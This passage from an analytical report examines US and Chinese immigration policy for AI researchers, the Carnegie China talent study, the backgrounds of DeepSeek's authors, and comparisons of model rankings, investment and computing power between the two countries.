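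The fee of $103,265 is a new proposal with a different legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published on 25 August, proposed charging it on every petition that counts towards the yearly limit of 85,000 visas. The department said the fee was meant to recover immigration costs and did not present it as a security measure. The public could comment until 24 September. Reuters reported that the final rule might come by the end of the year, but the department had apparently not issued it by early December.

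Reports differ on whether the proposed fee would affect Chinese students already in the United States. Stan (2026), in *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*, wrote that it would spare them. But in its summary of the rule, the Department of Homeland Security includes petitions for people with advanced American degrees among those subject to the fee. Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) also warns recent graduates that they would be affected if their employer is subject to the limit on H-1B visas.

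Universities and nonprofit research organisations would not pay the fee. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors and 41 work for companies, so the fee would affect one of the two main routes by which Chinese PhDs have settled there. It would hardly matter to a company offering someone millions of dollars. But the immigration lawyer Bo Cooper told McKenzie that the fee would make recent graduates and other early-career staff risky to hire, because the employer would get no refund if the petition failed and could lose the worker to a competitor.

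In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security also limited foreign students' stays to four years, where previously they could stay for as long as their course lasted. Many doctoral students need longer. The administration said the change would fight visa fraud and strengthen national security, according to The Star's *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026), while legal experts condemned it. Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*, found growing concern among Chinese students in the United States and those planning to go.

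Since 15 September 2026, China has restricted the departure of people who break its export controls, according to The News International. An ordinary conference author has little to fear from the rule as described, but officials could apply it more widely to people who know valuable technology. China would then retain more researchers because they could not leave. The rule might also deter Chinese researchers in America from going home, if they feared being unable to leave again.

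The next edition of the study will be harder to interpret than this one. China's retention rate would rise if jobs there improved, if US rules kept more Chinese researchers out, or if Chinese rules stopped more of them from leaving.

### Whether to admit more Chinese researchers

In his Washington Post article, which 凤凰网 summarised, Ma called for the repeal of the 2020 proclamation. His talk to the National Committee on United States–China Relations on 15 October was more broadly about how the United States could attract and keep top AI researchers.

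The study supports his premise well: people from China make up 36% of the US-based researchers in the sample, so American AI does rely on them. It gives less support to his remedy of revoking the proclamation. If the proclamation caused only a small part of the change, revoking it would bring back little of the lost share. Graduates of universities without military ties would still face the four-year limit and perhaps the new fee.

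Others had made the case for openness to foreign talent before the study came out. A paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, describes an American "capture effect", in which the country attracts strong foreign students, keeps many of them through their most productive years and turns their work into American research and companies. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the case more sharply in CSET's *Trump's Crackdown on Foreign Student Visas Could Derail Critical AI Research*. She said that anyone who wanted to help China win in AI would begin by disrupting the flow of talent to the United States.

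Sheehan and Zhuang want more certainty about visas, more research grants and better AI teaching in American high schools. Better teaching would address the shrinking share of top researchers who start out in the United States, a problem that no visa reform can solve.

Supporters of restriction worry mainly about what Chinese researchers might pass on or take home, which was Trump's reason for the proclamation. Law in Action's *Out-of-Date* raises the same concern about AI laboratories, where thousands of Chinese citizens study and work, and points to Beijing's efforts to recruit people with American training. It quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who has argued that rapid progress may make it necessary to "lock down the labs".

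Both sides cite similar statistics on Chinese researchers. Law in Action treats the finding that nearly 40% of top AI researchers at American institutions are of Chinese origin as a measure of US exposure to leaks and theft. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* uses China's large share of top researchers to show how much the United States would lose by alienating them. These figures can't show which view is right, because they include no data on leaks or theft.

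Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is more informative, and each camp can use it. Almost nine researchers stayed for every one who returned to China, which suggests that under a general ban the United States would lose far more talent than it denied to China. But those who returned "tended to be very high-impact", and one such person may matter more to the competition than several who stayed. Among them was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI has raised more than a billion dollars and makes models that many American start-ups now build on.

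The proclamation is also much narrower than a general ban. Judging it would require knowing how often people with ties to Chinese military institutions return to China or pass on technology, and Sheehan and Zhuang did not count them separately. ChinaFile's *The Right Way to Bring Chinese STEM Talent Back to the U.S.* (2021) accepted that illicit technology transfer was a legitimate concern but argued that many of the first Trump administration's measures were far broader than necessary.

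These arguments for restriction all came before the Carnegie China study, so none of them is a reply to it. Their supporters could accept its figures without changing their minds, since they never claimed that restrictions would increase the number of researchers in America. The study is harder to reconcile with the hope that keeping Chinese students out will hold China back. According to Hsiao, the Hoover and Stanford study argued that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap, because China trains so many frontier researchers itself. This also limits what Ma's proposal could achieve, since more of the students the United States might readmit now have good reasons to stay at home.

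## Whether more researchers mean a lead in AI

Many readers cared about the Carnegie China study because it seemed to imply that China is ahead in AI or soon will be. They reasoned that top researchers make the best models and that more of them now work in China. RT en Español put that conclusion in its headline about China's advantage in the AI race. 凤凰网 took a longer view, calling the race a marathon and the ability to train people China's hidden strength.

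Reporters who stressed American strengths also accepted the first premise. Zeyi Yang's article, as reprinted in The Straits Times, opens with the two countries competing for dominance in AI and treats recruiting scientists as part of that contest.

On the Carnegie Endowment's page, Ma and Yang call competition over models a proxy contest for talent, but they do not conclude that China's larger number of elite researchers puts it ahead. They write that American laboratories release the frontier models and Chinese ones follow. If the number of elite researchers decided the contest, their count implies that Chinese models should have been in front by 2025. Either the count includes the wrong people, or the researchers' work takes years to show up in models, or other things matter as much as researchers do.

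### Who makes the models

Companies make nearly all the leading models, while most of the study's leading institutions are universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI, which chooses them for technical advances, historical importance or citations. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, companies made 87 on their own, universities made one, and the two made five together. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for the year include Tsinghua, with four models, but not Peking University, which is first in the Carnegie China ranking.

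University researchers may have closer ties to leading AI companies in China than in the United States. 彭 (2026) interviewed Alex Lamb for *The Complementary in the Competitive*, published in Beijing Review, a Chinese state-run magazine. Lamb, who worked at Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind before joining Tsinghua in 2025, said that leading Chinese AI companies often have close relationships with universities. He gave the example of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. He said outsiders find it much harder to get any access to OpenAI or Anthropic.

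A frontier laboratory does not need many people. The seven main papers of the Chinese company DeepSeek have 356 authors in total, only 31 of whom worked on all seven, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. If the Carnegie China sample is representative, about 10,400 NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2025 and 8,800 in the United States. Either country could staff many laboratories of DeepSeek's size, so China's larger number of researchers is unlikely to decide which country has the best laboratory.

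A larger pool should still contain more exceptional researchers, who are the ones laboratories want. If they are equally common among authors in China and the United States, China has about 54% of the two countries' combined total. That is a modest advantage, and the figure excludes American company staff who do not publish.

A head count also doesn't measure how much one person can matter. The Carnegie China count would give Yang Zhilin the same weight as a student with one co-authored paper. Yang finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, about two years faster than usual. He had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him, but he went back to China, as Zijing Wu recounts in a July column in The Straits Times. That month his company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model that has ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

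### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The Hoover Institution's study is the best evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published it in June 2026, three months before the Carnegie China study. It updates their April 2025 study of 223 authors of DeepSeek's first five papers by adding the papers on its V3.2 and V4 models. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 85 authors have no known affiliations, so the share among all 356 could be from 41% to 65%.

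These figures contradict a popular account of DeepSeek. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes the company's breakthrough model of January 2025 to "a team entirely educated in China". Johnston and Zegart found that 126 of the 271 researchers had at least one affiliation outside China, and 80 had one in the United States. An affiliation can be a job or a visit, so these counts do not quite establish where the researchers were educated. But Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reports that about a quarter of the researchers in the 2025 edition had studied at American institutions.

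Experience abroad seems to be more common among the team's core, the 31 people on all seven papers. Only ten of them had never had a foreign affiliation, compared with the 16 or 17 expected from the rate for the whole group, though some of the other 21 may have unknown affiliations. The 80 authors with American ties also have the highest average citation count, at 4,108. But they may be older than their colleagues, and a few famous papers can greatly raise an average.

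Johnston and Zegart also report that most of the DeepSeek authors who trained in the United States went home, and that length of stay did not predict whether they would. This does not show that Chinese researchers in general do the same, because almost everyone on a DeepSeek paper had worked for or with a Chinese company, and a researcher who settled permanently at Google would not appear in the data. Sheehan and Zhuang, who began with people already in the United States, found almost nine in ten still there six years later. The finding about length of stay is weaker still, since only 13 of DeepSeek's authors had spent five years or more in the United States.

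The main result holds despite these objections. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built models close to the frontier with a team in which probably at least half had never studied or worked abroad. The study also distinguishes people who returned to China from those who never left, which the Carnegie China data do not do. Both groups are large at DeepSeek.

### How close Chinese models are

Stanford HAI compares American and Chinese models by their scores on Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The scores work like chess ratings. Under the usual formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, excluding ties. The last column of the table applies this formula. The May 2023 scores are Rogelberg's rounded figures.

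| Date | Top American model | Top Chinese model | American lead | Expected share of votes for the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | over 85% |
| February 2025 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 56% |

Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" and puts the American lead in March at 2.7%. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. The lead is clearer when expressed as an expected 56 votes out of 100, a small advantage that had grown over the previous year.

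That growth did not quickly bring Chinese models closer to the top. China's share of researchers probably passed America's in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model was five points behind the top model. Thirteen months later, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind. These figures don't support the view that talent is important, but they are only weak evidence against it because the gap changes with every major release.

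Arena may also make the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI warns that developers may be able to swap versions of a model without a public record, and that a model may rank highly partly because it has been adapted to the platform. People voting on ordinary answers may not notice which model is better at very hard work. In September, Lamb described Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the first Chinese model to show really strong agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. He said that Chinese laboratories had not yet shown similar strength in frontier-level mathematics and physics.

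China's position is stronger among open-weight models. In August 2024 the best open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1, and it was seven points behind the best closed model. By March 2026 the best was Chinese, Z.ai's GLM-5, but the gap had grown to 49 points.

Lamb called the period since DeepSeek's breakthrough "a bit of a holding pattern", in which Western models lead and sometimes seem to pull away, until a new Chinese release closes the gap again. That description still fits in December 2026. The strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind, so the claim that China is ahead is wrong about current models.

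### Papers, money and computing power

The two countries lead in different parts of AI. The first row of the table comes from the Carnegie China study. The other figures come from Stanford HAI's report, either directly or through *Inside the AI Index* (Rogelberg and Lynch, 2026).

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the NeurIPS 2025 sample, by workplace | 34% | 41% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
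| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Data centres | 5,427 | fewer than 543 |
| Industrial robot installations | 34,200 | over 295,000 |

The Carnegie China study counts authors of papers, and China leads in papers. China published 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. *AI dominates the 4th International Congress of Basic Science in Beijing* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that Nature's ranking of research in all fields in 2025 also put China first, with the United States second. The United States leads in notable models, which depend much more on money and chips than papers do.

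Private investment comes to about $32 million for each estimated NeurIPS author working in the United States and $1.2 million for each one in China. Lynch warns that such comparisons understate Chinese spending because the government also invests through guidance funds. The funds put an estimated $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023. If a quarter of that had gone to AI in equal yearly amounts, it would have added $9.5 billion a year, and American investment would still be 13 times as large. The funds may have spent more than that on AI in recent years, but closing the gap would have taken vastly more.

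The figures for computing power are less precise. The number of data centres does not show their size, and the largest American developers no longer disclose how much computing power they use to train their models. Stanford HAI still finds that American models use the most computation. It also notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so the American advantage depends on a foreign supplier.

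Lamb sees hardware as China's bigger constraint. He explained that the United States and other countries restrict exports of advanced chip technology to China, including the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Without enough chips, additional researchers can run fewer large experiments, so an extra thousand should help China less than they would help a country with computing power to spare.

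Clever research can partly make up for a lack of hardware. DeepSeek simplified R1's training by using a method that doesn't require a separate model to judge its answers, and R1 performed well against systems that cost more. But American researchers also find ways to make models more efficient. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used carefully selected training data to make a model that achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, with almost 90 times fewer parameters.

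China also has an advantage in electricity. David Fishman, an energy analyst whom Rogelberg quotes, said that its spare generating capacity has never fallen below 80%, while Goldman Sachs expects the ageing American grid to hold back AI in the United States. But Chinese companies need chips to use that electricity for AI. According to Beijing Review, Huawei is designing vertically stacked circuits to get more from chips made without extreme ultraviolet light. If that succeeds, China's researchers will have more computing power, and their numbers will matter more.

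### Rival views of what talent does

Most of the arguments about talent and the AI race came before the Carnegie China study. In June 2026, CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* described a contest that had moved beyond chips, data and computing power to researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The headline overstates the contrast, since what researchers can achieve depends on the technology they have.

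Li, the analyst at RSIS in Singapore, said in the same report that when fewer students and mid-career engineers move between the two countries, "what stops moving is the tacit layer," according to the extract in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people have but rarely write down. If it matters as much as Li suggests, a researcher's value depends partly on where they have worked, which the Carnegie China study does not count. DeepSeek's 80 authors with American ties probably brought such knowledge to China.

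Brookings also puts people ahead of chips and subsidies, but it stresses the cultural and structural conditions in which they work. Some in China see those conditions as a weakness of their country. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, reported an academic's warning in July that China must overhaul its innovation system or risk a decline in its power. The academic complained that rigid bureaucratic metrics stifle creative breakthroughs. If those metrics reward papers, China could keep adding conference authors without adding breakthroughs at the same rate.

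Others treat talent as one strength among several. A report by the bank JPMorganChase lists China's "deep bench" of AI engineers alongside cheap models, energy and control over parts of the hardware supply chain, but still places the United States ahead in frontier models and advanced computing. Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that China was the big winner of the technology war. He cited share valuations, wider adoption of AI and electricity, but did not mention researchers.

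Lamb's interview came out the day after the Carnegie China study, so he had probably not seen it when he spoke. He went further than Ma and Yang do on numbers, saying that "Most of the world's good AI engineers are in China", but he still thought the best Western models were usually ahead. Someone can therefore believe that China has most of the good AI engineers and reject the conclusion that it leads in AI.

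Beijing Review presented the US and Chinese systems as complementary and argued that competition need not rule out cooperation. Lamb said that the United States concentrates resources in a few secretive laboratories, while China funds a larger number of smaller, more open companies. Each side does benefit from the other to some extent, since American start-ups build on Moonshot's open-weight models and DeepSeek employed people with American training. But companies can gain from each other's work while their governments try to prevent it, and Beijing Review, a state magazine, had an obvious interest in stressing cooperation on the day of a summit.

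The word "race" is also open to question. In June, Ryan Hass discussed the two countries' different strategies with Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* China installs almost nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, so it may be ahead in something important even if its language models are not the best.

Most comments on the study were more cautious than the headlines. On its page for Ma's October talk, NCUSCR called researchers the most important people in the competition and said the supply of top talent was limited. Neither that page nor Ma's Washington Post article claimed that China's larger share of researchers had put it ahead in AI.

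### Whether China's numbers could matter later

Having more researchers is more plausibly a sign of a future lead in AI than of a current one. Many authors in the sample are students, and they probably include people who will lead laboratories in ten years. If more of them build careers in China, its companies will have a larger pool of experienced staff to choose from.

The AI Index seems to contradict the second premise, that more top researchers work in China. Lynch writes that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". Digital Science's count puts China far ahead, so the two must cover different populations. The AI Index figure does not refute Ma and Yang's, because it includes developers, a much broader group than NeurIPS authors. But a forecast based on the whole AI workforce would start with the United States ahead.

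The AI Index is more favourable to China on migration. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year. This implies that for every 100 people who moved there in 2017, 11 did so in the latest year and about 55 the year before, so roughly half of the decline came in a single year. Some of the latest drop may be an artefact, if recent movers take time to appear in the data.

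Even a much smaller decline would matter, because two-thirds of the US-based researchers in the Carnegie China sample came from other countries. According to Rogelberg, however, more researchers were still arriving in the United States than leaving. American laboratories could also keep hiring the few hundred people they most need while the wider supply shrinks, as long as they can offer far more money and chips.

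The performance of future models will help to show which view is right. If talent is the deciding input, Chinese laboratories should narrow the gap with American ones even while they have far fewer chips. The gap did narrow between 2023 and early 2025, but it had widened slightly by March 2026. If Chinese laboratories catch up only once they can get enough advanced chips, hardware will look like the more important constraint.
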